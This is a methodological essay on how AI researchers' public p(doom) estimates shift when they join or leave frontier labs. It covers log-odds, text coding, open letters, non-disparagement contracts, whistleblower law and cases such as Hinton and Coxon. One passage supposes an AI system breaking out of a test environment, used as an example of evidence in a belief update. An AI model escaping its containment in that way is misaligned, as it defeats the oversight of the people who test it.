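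Conditions matter because they can hide a change of view about timing. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe p(doom) as typically the probability of human extinction this century. They distinguish it from the probability of extinction given transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If nearly all the danger comes from such AI, then:

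p(doom) ≈ probability that transformative AI arrives this century × probability of doom if it does

Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI at 50%, and the chance that it would lead to doom if it arrived at 20%, has a p(doom) of 10%. Suppose they join a lab, see an impressive unreleased model and raise their estimate of the chance of transformative AI to 90%. Their p(doom) rises to 18%, even though they think such AI is no more dangerous than before.

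Small differences in wording can also change researchers' answers. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome from all causes involving AI.

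The figures are also imprecise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton has also given a figure above 50% as his independent impression, before taking other people's opinions into account. An investigator who recorded one of these figures before a job change and the other after it would find a large effect even though Hinton's views had not changed.

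### Lists of estimates

Several websites collect p(doom) figures. They are useful for finding statements but provide poor data for a before-and-after comparison, because they tend to keep one answer per person. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that many people give no time horizon. The list's note on Hinton mentions an earlier figure of 10%. An older version of the page had a different note, since removed, about AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years.

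Other lists have the same problem. An August 2025 copy of a popular list, on the website Sizzltek, puts Elon Musk at 10–30% and gives no dates. The range later became 10–20%. An investigator could recover such changes from archived copies, but the date of an edit shows when an editor found a quotation, not when the speaker changed their mind.

Estimates also lose meaning when they are copied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 50%. But in 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover, in one particular scenario, below 10% or above 90%. The 50% may be the midpoint of that range.

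One list records some financial interests. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI, and describes the flag as an observation about professional constraints rather than an accusation of dishonesty. The flag is a good idea, but its definition is too narrow for a study of job and funding changes because it leaves out salaried researchers who own shares and people whose grants depend on AI seeming dangerous. A study would also need the dates on which each interest began and ended. The job titles on these lists don't provide those dates and can be outdated. PauseAI still places Yann LeCun at Meta, although he has since founded his own company.

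### Measuring changes in log-odds

Even with two answers to the same question, an investigator has to choose how to compare them. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points. But someone who goes from 1% to 5% now thinks catastrophe five times as likely, while someone who goes from 50% to 54% has barely changed their mind. Log-odds capture this difference. For a probability p,

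log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The log-odds of 1% are −4.60 and those of 5% are −2.94, a change of about 1.65. Going from 50% to 54% is a change of only 0.16.

Log-odds also make the parallel-trends assumption more plausible. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, people who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is should all shift by the same amount in log-odds, whatever probability they started from. Suppose an AI system breaks out of a test environment, and everyone thinks this is three times as likely to happen if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. Everyone's odds triple, so their log-odds rise by ln 3, or 1.10. A person at 1% goes to about 3%, a rise of 2 percentage points, while a person at 50% goes to 75%, a rise of 25. If one of them had changed jobs that month, the difference in percentage points would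 look like an effect of the job.

Log-odds work poorly for extreme probabilities. Published figures for Roman Yampolskiy include 99% and 99.99%. The gap between them is 4.6 in log-odds, almost three times the change from 1% to 5%, though it may reflect only emphasis. Log-odds are also undefined for a p(doom) of exactly 0%. One remedy is to treat everything below 0.5% as 0.5% and everything above 99.5% as 99.5%, then check whether other cut-offs change the result.

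Researchers' views can also change a lot in a year, and the figures they state can vary widely from day to day. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year, or 1.8 in log-odds. Christiano has written that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, as his imprecise belief fluctuates. The difference between 33% and 66% is 1.4 in log-odds, nearly as much as between 1% and 5%. Such fluctuation is another reason to collect several readings on each side of a job change, and to give little weight to the two decimal places in Robins's figure.

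### Signatures on open letters

Unlike interviews, an open letter presents everyone with the same wording at about the same time, but a signature reveals little about the signer's p(doom).

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories of a letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and received 37 responses. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. They had signed mainly to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. The respondents may not be typical, but their answers show that an investigator cannot treat a signature as agreement with the text.

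In 2026, Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter is a policy request that someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign as readily as someone at 50%.

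*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's signatures from the day it was published, includes both Coxon and Hubinger. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, so having signed doesn't distinguish between them. Of the 1,134 signatories in that copy, 267 were anonymous, and nobody could follow them through a change of job. The risk of signing also varied. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the day after publication. Their employees therefore risked little by signing from then on.

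A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the person may have disagreed, hesitated or never seen the letter. And since each letter makes a different request, an investigator can't measure a change in someone's views by comparing whether they signed one in 2023 and another in 2026. Signatures would work best as a secondary check. If joining a lab appears to lower people's risk claims, recent joiners should also be less likely than similar outsiders to sign a letter about those risks.

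### A procedure for coding text

Most of what researchers reveal about their views is in ordinary prose. The procedure below, which is a proposal, would turn it into scores.

1. Choose the people and the time windows before reading anything. The windows might be six months long, from two years before the move to two years after, with the same calendar dates for comparable stayers. Then collect every statement in each window, from papers, posts, talks, interviews and testimony, and note who asked the question and how they worded it.

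2. Remove names, employers and dates. Company names become "Company A" and "Company B", so that raters can still score judgements of conduct. Less obvious clues have to go too: a mention of GPT-4 dates a passage to 2023 or later, and "we" may reveal an insider. As a test, ask the raters to guess whether each passage comes from before or after the move. If they guess right much more than half the time, the masking has failed.

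3. Have at least two raters score the passages independently and in random order. They score each of the four components separately and can answer "not stated". For a probability they also record the outcome, time horizon and condition. They need a rule for second-hand claims, because Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone is a report of other people's views.

4. Report how well the raters agree on each component, before they discuss their differences.

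5. Combine the scores into one value per person per window, so that a researcher who posts every day doesn't count for more than one who writes twice a year.

Raw agreement can be misleading when a component is rare. Suppose that two raters read 100 passages, and each finds a judgement of a company in 10 of them. They agree on 90 passages overall, but on only 5 of the 15 in which either of them found a judgement. They would agree on about 82 passages by chance, since both answer "not stated" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

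Language models could score far more text than people can. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is a modest precedent. It used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews, and nine of those objections became statements in the survey. Mistakes there did little harm because Claude was only helping to draft questions. A model that scores the outcome itself needs a much stricter test against human raters, on passages not used to write its instructions.

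A single accuracy figure, even a high one, would not show whether a model's errors bias the results. Suppose a model matches the human raters on 90% of passages. If its errors are random, they mostly add noise. But if it overrates the alarm in what people write after leaving a lab, leaving will appear to increase alarm even if it has no effect. An investigator should therefore report accuracy separately for movers and stayers, and for the periods before and after the move. Good results on another subject, such as posts about elections, would not show that the model rates statements about AI risk accurately.

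Masking may also fail with language models, because a model may be able to identify who made a famous statement from its training data. Frontier labs also make many of the best models, so a lab's own model might be used to score criticism of that lab. A sensible precaution would be to use models from several companies and compare their scores for criticism of labs.

### Selective quotation, changing questions and silence

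Even good raters can't produce reliable data from bad sources. The headline of Bove's article gave Christiano's 10–20% figure and left out his 50%, while Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, whether or not AI takes over. The gap between 15%, the midpoint of the headline range, and 46% is 1.6 in log-odds, so an investigator who used a news story for one date and a list for the next could mistake an editor's choice for a change of mind. Using the full interviews and posts avoids this error.

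Changes in the questions are harder to deal with, because a job move may itself affect what interviewers ask. Journalists will ask about extinction when someone resigns in protest, and about products when someone founds a company. The first person will seem more worried and the second less, even if neither has changed their view. Audiences also differ, which is a particular difficulty with statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Investigators can limit the effect of different questions by comparing only answers to similar ones, but they then have to discard much of what they have collected.

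An investigator should treat silence as missing data, never as a lack of concern. People may be silent because nobody asked them, because a contract forbids an answer, or because they dislike the question. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said that he had never liked the term and gave no number, according to Obsolete. Some of the most worried people also object to the question. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page linked to a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, criticises assigning a single p(doom). Refusals should have their own category, because a rise in refusals after people join labs would be evidence that the job affects what they say, even if it doesn't change what they believe.

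Investigators can also work out how much silence might affect the average. For example, ten researchers might join labs. Six keep talking about risk, and their p(doom) falls by an average of 4 percentage points relative to stayers. The other four go quiet. If the quiet four have not changed their views, the average change for all ten is −2.4 points. If each of the four has privately become more worried by 6 points, the average change is zero.

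## When the freedom to speak changes but the belief does not

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab privately thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. In interviews she says 10%, because a higher figure would make trouble for her colleagues. Then she resigns and starts saying 20%. If the colleagues who stayed still say 10%, the difference-in-differences estimate is +10 percentage points. This correctly measures the change in what she says, but her belief hasn't changed.

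A public claim is what someone says under their own name. A private belief is what they would say if nothing depended on the answer. The difference between them is a gap:

claim = belief + gap

This researcher's gap is −10 points while she works at the lab and 0 after she leaves. A job change can also alter the belief and the gap together, and the changes may cancel out. Another researcher might say 12% in public while privately believing 20%, lower their private estimate to 12% after a reassuring last project at the lab, and then leave. Their public claim stays at 12%, although they have changed their mind and gained the freedom to speak.

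Policymakers who rely on what lab employees tell them need to know about the gap, whatever causes it. Someone studying whether money distorts researchers' judgement needs to know whether their beliefs changed, which public statements alone do not reveal.

### Contracts, guidance and loyalty

Some limits on speech are contractual. A confidentiality agreement covers a lab's secrets and normally still binds researchers after they leave. They can still state a p(doom), but perhaps not the evidence behind it. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. It most obviously covers criticism of the company's conduct, but a cautious person might wonder whether it also covers saying that the company's technology could kill everyone. Labs may also review papers before publication. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had added a review of papers on sensitive topics, and that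 a manager had told researchers writing about recommendation systems to strike a positive tone.

Other limits are informal. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 later wrote in an online comment that staff checked all external communications for risks to the company's reputation as well as for secrets. If a journalist asked a researcher about extinction, the researcher was supposed to call such talk unhelpful alarmism with roots in science fiction, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and turn to its benefits for health or the climate. By this account, the resistance came from middle managers, not from the top, and softening the guidance took months of internal lobbying.

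This is one person's recollection, but other evidence is consistent with it. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that DeepMind publicly distanced itself from a paper on how AI could wipe out humanity, although one of its researchers, Marcus Hutter, had co-written it. Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive who left DeepMind in late 2025, told TIME that he "only told half the story" in his years promoting technology companies.

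Guidance of this sort can damage a study more than silence does. An investigator can treat silence as missing data, but any rater would score a statement that follows the script as very low concern.

The guidance can also change while the researcher stays in the same job. In April 2025, DeepMind published a 145-page safety paper that discussed risks that could "permanently destroy humanity" (Fortune, 2025). Lila Ibrahim, one of its senior executives, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and was still discussing the subject publicly in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A DeepMind researcher could therefore have given the scripted answer in 2018 and talked openly about extinction in 2025 without changing jobs or opinions. If a study compared people who left DeepMind with that researcher, the effect of the looser guidance would look like growing alarm, and the estimated effect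 of leaving would be too low.

A safety researcher still at Google DeepMind has described in an online discussion how a large company can limit what employees say without banning any opinion. The company lets employees give interviews if it trusts them not to cause bad headlines, and those who cause them anyway will probably stop getting permission. The researcher considers this normal professional conduct and thinks influence inside the lab is worth accepting the limits.

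Such pressure can also push researchers to sound more worried. Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports that he told New York Magazine that OpenAI saw a need to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised danger and cast its competitors as the villains. If he is right, some people who leave Anthropic could sound less worried once they are freer to speak.

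### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, and he refused. TIME reported that this put about $2 million of his equity at risk, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

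Vox made the terms public on 17 May. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Vested equity is company shares that an employee already owns, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had earned.

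Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He conceded that the exit papers had included a provision for cancelling vested equity but said he had not known about it. Vox then reported on company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Vox also found two cases in which the company had given people seven days to sign.

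Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, but not those whose agreements also bound the company not to criticise them. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, 不懂经 notes, but he could not have known that in April, so a study of incentives should record what he stood to lose when he decided.

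His refusal shows that he valued the freedom to speak very highly. The people who signed weren't necessarily hiding anything, since someone with no criticism to make would also have had good reason to sign.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). They argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the dangers of their systems (quoted in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They said ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws focus on illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that block criticism over risk, and to create anonymous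 channels to boards and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two who had already left did the same, even though OpenAI had announced the release from the contract twelve days earlier. The contract was evidently not the only reason people stayed anonymous.

### The rules in 2026

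Google had a similar dispute after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military work. She told the BBC that she would ignore a contractual ban on ever criticising the company. Other British employees then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not apply the ban to former employees, and it has dropped the part that outlasts employment from new contracts, though existing contracts still contain it. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori's resignation with the change of policy. An anonymous employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) said that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

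OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained such clauses and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage people from raising such concerns publicly. These changes leave confidentiality obligations in place.

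Former employees may also have a financial reason to be careful. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who started a company in 2026, told Fortune (2026) that his OpenAI equity was still locked up and was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. No clause stops Ho from saying that OpenAI is dangerous, but he would lose money if enough investors agreed with him. An investigator who assumes that a person's financial interest ends on their last day at work will often be wrong.

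California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets some of the 2024 letter's requests. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection applies even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

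But the protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't protect an employee who tells a newspaper or podcast that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone.

British law can protect workers who disclose information to the press, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. But the worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and disclosures to the press must meet further conditions. A general opinion about where AI is heading would probably not qualify.

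### Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, is the best-known case of someone leaving a lab in order to speak. He announced his departure from Google on 1 May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. News reports presented it as a resignation in protest. Hinton corrected them the same day, saying he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

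Geoffrey Hinton's view had changed before he left Google. In 2015, when he already worked there, he told the New Yorker that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In March 2023, while Google was still paying him, he told CBS News that it might be 20 years away or less, and that until quite recently he had thought it would take 20 to 50. Asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable".

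Hinton gave two main reasons for the change, both of which he could have arrived at in any job. The latest language models could do things he had not expected so soon. His own work on computers that resemble the brain had also persuaded him that digital systems might be the better learners, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns.

Geoffrey Hinton said that leaving Google let him speak more freely. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that he couldn't do so while Google paid him. He didn't cite a contract or an instruction. He seems to have limited himself out of loyalty, so a change in Google's rules might not have freed him to speak.

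Leaving probably made him willing to say more, but it did not cause his change of mind. It is hard to tell how much more he was willing to say, because his answer to CBS was brief and gave no probability to compare with his later estimates. His new date for human-level AI is also weak evidence of how freely he could speak at Google, because an AI company has little reason to discourage an employee from saying that the technology is advancing quickly.

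Hinton's case also shows the danger of wide time windows. If an investigator averaged his statements over the six months before May 2023 and the six months after, some of the "before" statements would reflect his old view, and the estimate would attribute to his departure a change in belief that came earlier. The investigator would need monthly measurements to separate the change in belief from the effect of leaving.

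### Anonymous answers and signed ones

Nobody appears to have tested AI researchers for a gap between speech and belief before and after a job change. The most direct way would be to ask the same people the same question with and without their names attached. Suppose that people who leave a lab and colleagues who stay give these average probabilities of catastrophe (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
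|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers, signed | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| Stayers, signed | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Leavers, anonymous | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Stayers, anonymous | 18% | 20% | +2 |

The estimated effect of leaving is 10 − 1 = 9 points on signed claims but 3 − 2 = 1 point on anonymous ones. If the anonymous answers are sincere, 8 of the 9 points come from greater freedom to speak.

Researchers' survey answers may not be sincere if the researchers can be identified. In a team of six, a job title and a start date are enough to identify someone, and the survey needs a code to link each person's answers over time. Randomised response, an established survey method, gives people better protection. Each respondent privately tosses a coin before answering, say, whether they put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. On heads they answer yes regardless, and on tails they tell the truth. If 70 out of 100 people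 say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 20 or so are truthful answers from the 50 who got tails, which suggests that 40% of the whole group put the chance above 10%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin or the person's opinion. A no does reveal an opinion, so the investigator should word the question so that yes is the answer people might want to hide.

This method is less precise than a direct question answered honestly. With 100 respondents, the standard error of its estimate is about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about three and a half times as many respondents, and frontier labs employ a limited number of safety researchers.

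Even a perfectly anonymous survey would show only what researchers believe now. A researcher who has talked themselves into an opinion that suits their employer will give it sincerely whether or not the survey is anonymous. Matching answers would rule out researchers deliberately shading what they say, but not the influence of money on what they believe.

### Private forecasts and public interviews

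Forecasting contests can add a reason to be honest. A common rule gives each forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the difference between their stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If they say 10% to please an employer, they expect 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17. If the organisers keep individual forecasts secret, the employer can't see the lower number, so the forecaster gets a higher expected penalty without pleasing anyone.

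Rewarding accurate forecasts can't work for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. It could work for events that come sooner, such as whether any lab will report a critical safety incident within a year. An investigator could compare a researcher's sealed forecast with their answer to the same question in an interview that month, both before and after a job change. If the two differed before the researcher left but matched afterwards, that would be good evidence that the job had affected what they said. It would be only weak evidence about their p(doom), because someone may be candid about next year's incidents but guarded about extinction.

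Private emails and messages that emerge in lawsuits could extend the comparison to earlier years, but lawyers choose them to help their clients. People also adjust what they say to colleagues, so private messages aren't always sincere.

### When a restriction lifts

The best existing example of a rule change that affected people who were not changing jobs is OpenAI's May 2024 release of former employees from the speech restrictions in their exit agreements. Someone who had signed in 2023 had the same job, the same knowledge of OpenAI and, in most cases, the same shares the day after the release as the day before, but no longer faced the same threat for speaking.

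An investigator could compare what former OpenAI employees said before and after their release from the non-disparagement agreement, using former employees of other labs as a comparison group. The agreement restricted criticism of OpenAI, so their judgements of the company's conduct should become harsher, while the probabilities and dates in their forecasts should stay about the same. If the probabilities also rose, either they had interpreted the agreement broadly or something else had alarmed them.

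Other events could also have prompted former OpenAI employees to speak. The leaders of the company's team for controlling superintelligence had resigned the same month, and journalists were looking for former employees to interview. Former employees of other labs didn't receive the same attention, so comparing the two groups would not remove its effect. It is also hard to establish who had signed the agreement, because it forbade people to say so. William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. He signed the open letter in June. This would be consistent with a restriction having held him back, but he may also have needed time to decide what to say, or preferred to speak alongside others.

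Google's new contracts allow a different comparison, between people who joined DeepMind shortly before the change, whose contracts ban criticism for life, and those who joined shortly after, whose contracts do not. The two groups probably hold similar views, since few people would have timed their applications around a clause they had not heard of. If the ban deters criticism, the later group should criticise Google more often after leaving. But it will take years for enough of them to leave, and Google's statement that it does not apply the ban to former employees may already have reduced the difference between the groups. A null result could mean that the ban never deterred anyone, or only that people believed Google's assurance.

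SB 53 would be a poor test of public claims because it protects reports to officials and managers. It may still produce useful figures, because from 2027 California's attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports under the law. A rise in those reports while public statements stayed the same would suggest that lab employees have concerns they do not voice publicly. Without names, though, nobody could link the reports to people who later changed jobs.

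## Leaving a lab: did the view cause the move?

Researchers who resign from frontier labs choose when to leave, and many leave because of their views on AI. Their parting warnings may therefore reflect why they left rather than any effect of leaving. To separate the two, an investigator needs to know what they said before resigning and when they decided to leave.

### Selection and anticipation

Selection and anticipation can both make a leaver's claims change before the leaving date. With selection, a change of view leads the employee to leave, and their claims would have diverged from those of stayers even without the move. With anticipation, the coming departure changes what the employee says. Someone with a new job lined up may speak more openly, while someone waiting for shares to vest may say less than usual.

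Exact definitions need one piece of notation. Let Y⁰ be the claim that a person would make at a given date if they were never going to leave. Then:

selection bias = leavers' average change in Y⁰ − stayers' average change in Y⁰

anticipation effect = leavers' average claim before the move − their average Y⁰ at that date

A difference-in-differences estimate mixes both of these with the effect of leaving:

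estimate = true effect of leaving + selection bias − anticipation effect

Suppose that leaving raises people's stated p(doom) by 5 percentage points. The leavers' figure would have risen 6 points even if they had stayed, while the stayers' rose 2, so selection bias adds 4 points to the estimate. By the first reading, the leavers had already decided to go and were speaking more openly, which had raised their stated p(doom) by 3 points and so takes 3 points off the measured rise. The estimate is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, which is close to the true effect only because the two errors nearly cancel.

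One way to tell selection from anticipation is to imagine that the researcher can't leave, perhaps because their visa depends on the job. Their claims would still rise under selection, but not under anticipation, because they would have no departure to prepare for.

In real data, the date the person decided to leave is the best substitute for this thought experiment. A change that began before leaving was a prospect points to selection, while one that began between the decision and the last day could be selection or an effect of leaving. The public announcement is a poor guide to the date of the decision. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his own announcement, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), so he had clearly decided some time earlier. An investigator should ask leavers when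 they decided, and check their answers against letters of notice or messages from the time.

### Plotting leavers against stayers

An event study shows when the leavers' claims began to diverge. Its equation replaces the single "after the move" term with a separate one for each month:

claim = person effect + month effect + Σ βₖ × (this is month k from the person's departure) + error

Here k is the number of months since the departure, with negative values for months before it, and the terms for k are always 0 for stayers. Each βₖ is the gap between leavers and stayers in that month, compared with the gap in a reference month. For resignations, a month about a year before the departure is a safer reference than the last month before it, which investigators often use. The last month is a bad choice because the leavers may already have changed by then.

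The figures below are invented. They give the average p(doom) of each group, in per cent, at three-month intervals.

| Months from departure | −12 | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 10 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| Stayers | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 7 |

The gap later settles at 7 points, but 4 of those had appeared three months before anyone left, which is evidence against a simple effect of leaving. The other 3 may not be an effect of leaving either, since the gap had also grown by 3 points between months −6 and −3. An investigator who had only the readings at months −3 and 0 would miss both the earlier growth and the later decline, and would estimate the effect of leaving at 14 − 4 = 10 points.

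A chart with no early gap would be weaker evidence than it looks that leaving changed researchers' claims. If a researcher learns something alarming on Monday and resigns on Friday, their claims jump in the month they leave, just as they would if leaving had caused the change. Researchers may also worry in private for a year and say nothing in public until they leave.

### Why a resignation letter is a bad "after" measurement

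The highest figure in the table is for the month of departure, which is probably realistic. People resign in protest when their alarm or anger is strongest, and some of it may subside. Labour economists met the same problem in studies of job training. People tend to enrol just after their earnings have dipped, so their earnings often recover even if the training was useless.

The writer of a resignation letter also wants to explain a decision that involved sacrifice, and often to persuade others, so they naturally choose their strongest reasons for leaving and omit their doubts. Researchers who stay write no comparable letter, so comparing a leaver's letter with a stayer's interview answer breaks the rule that both groups should face similar questions.

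Most people who leave a lab don't publish a letter. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AI at or above human level, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the others as "individually giving up". Few of them became known for public warnings. Suppose ten people leave a lab. Two estimate the risk at 40% in published letters, while the other eight privately estimate it at 12%. The average for all ten is 17.6%, less than half the published figure.

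An investigator could get a better "after" measurement by asking leavers and stayers the same question six months or a year later. The resignation letter is still useful for dating the move and learning the person's stated reason.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on 8 September in seven posts on X. In the first post, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces that post, which had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count.

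Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, and Coxon left after four, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* from an interview with him. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", Coxon said. (paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, but that fits neither the four months nor his statement that he was two months short of vesting.) He gave up his Anthropic shares when the company was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his shares in OpenAI.

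He was arguably harsher on OpenAI, the company he still partly owned, than on Anthropic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if money had shaped his warning. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while crediting Anthropic's staff with understanding them well. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that leaving changed his mind.

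For that, an investigator would need to know what he had said earlier, and there is very little to go on. The newsletter writer Alberto reports that Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears and that the resignation was his first tweet. That isn't quite the whole record, because his name is on "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026. Sorted into the four components of a risk claim, his public statements look like this:

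| | Before September 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | None known | People building AI believe it "could kill us all" |
| Date | None known | Things could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
| Policy | Government help with tools for a slowdown | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities |
| Companies' conduct | None known | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly |

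*OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay* (Parekh, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal interview that gives the date. The table doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison. Only the policy row has an entry in both columns, and those two entries may not show a change, since someone who already wanted a ban in July could have signed the letter as a step towards one.

He has given his own account of how his views developed. According to 不懂经, he told New York magazine that the work had at first felt much like mathematics research. By the end, he was frightened of the models Anthropic was about to train, or at least the generation after them. He decided to resign after a conversation with the company's head of research about its plans for the coming year. He had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it approached, and was dismayed that some of the people involved no longer expected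 regulation to arrive in time.

If this account is accurate, Coxon's view caused his move. But something he learned at work helped cause the view, so selection and new information were both involved. An event study would probably show his alarm rising before he left, but that would not show that the job had no effect, because working at the lab may have changed his mind before he left. However, Coxon gave this account after his resignation had made him famous, and people tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were.

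### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Several of Coxon's colleagues made similar claims that week and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's posts with his estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

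These statements are strong evidence that some people can warn of extinction while working for a lab. Anthropic reportedly hoped to list its shares about five weeks later, so its staff had a strong financial reason to avoid frightening claims, if such claims put investors off.

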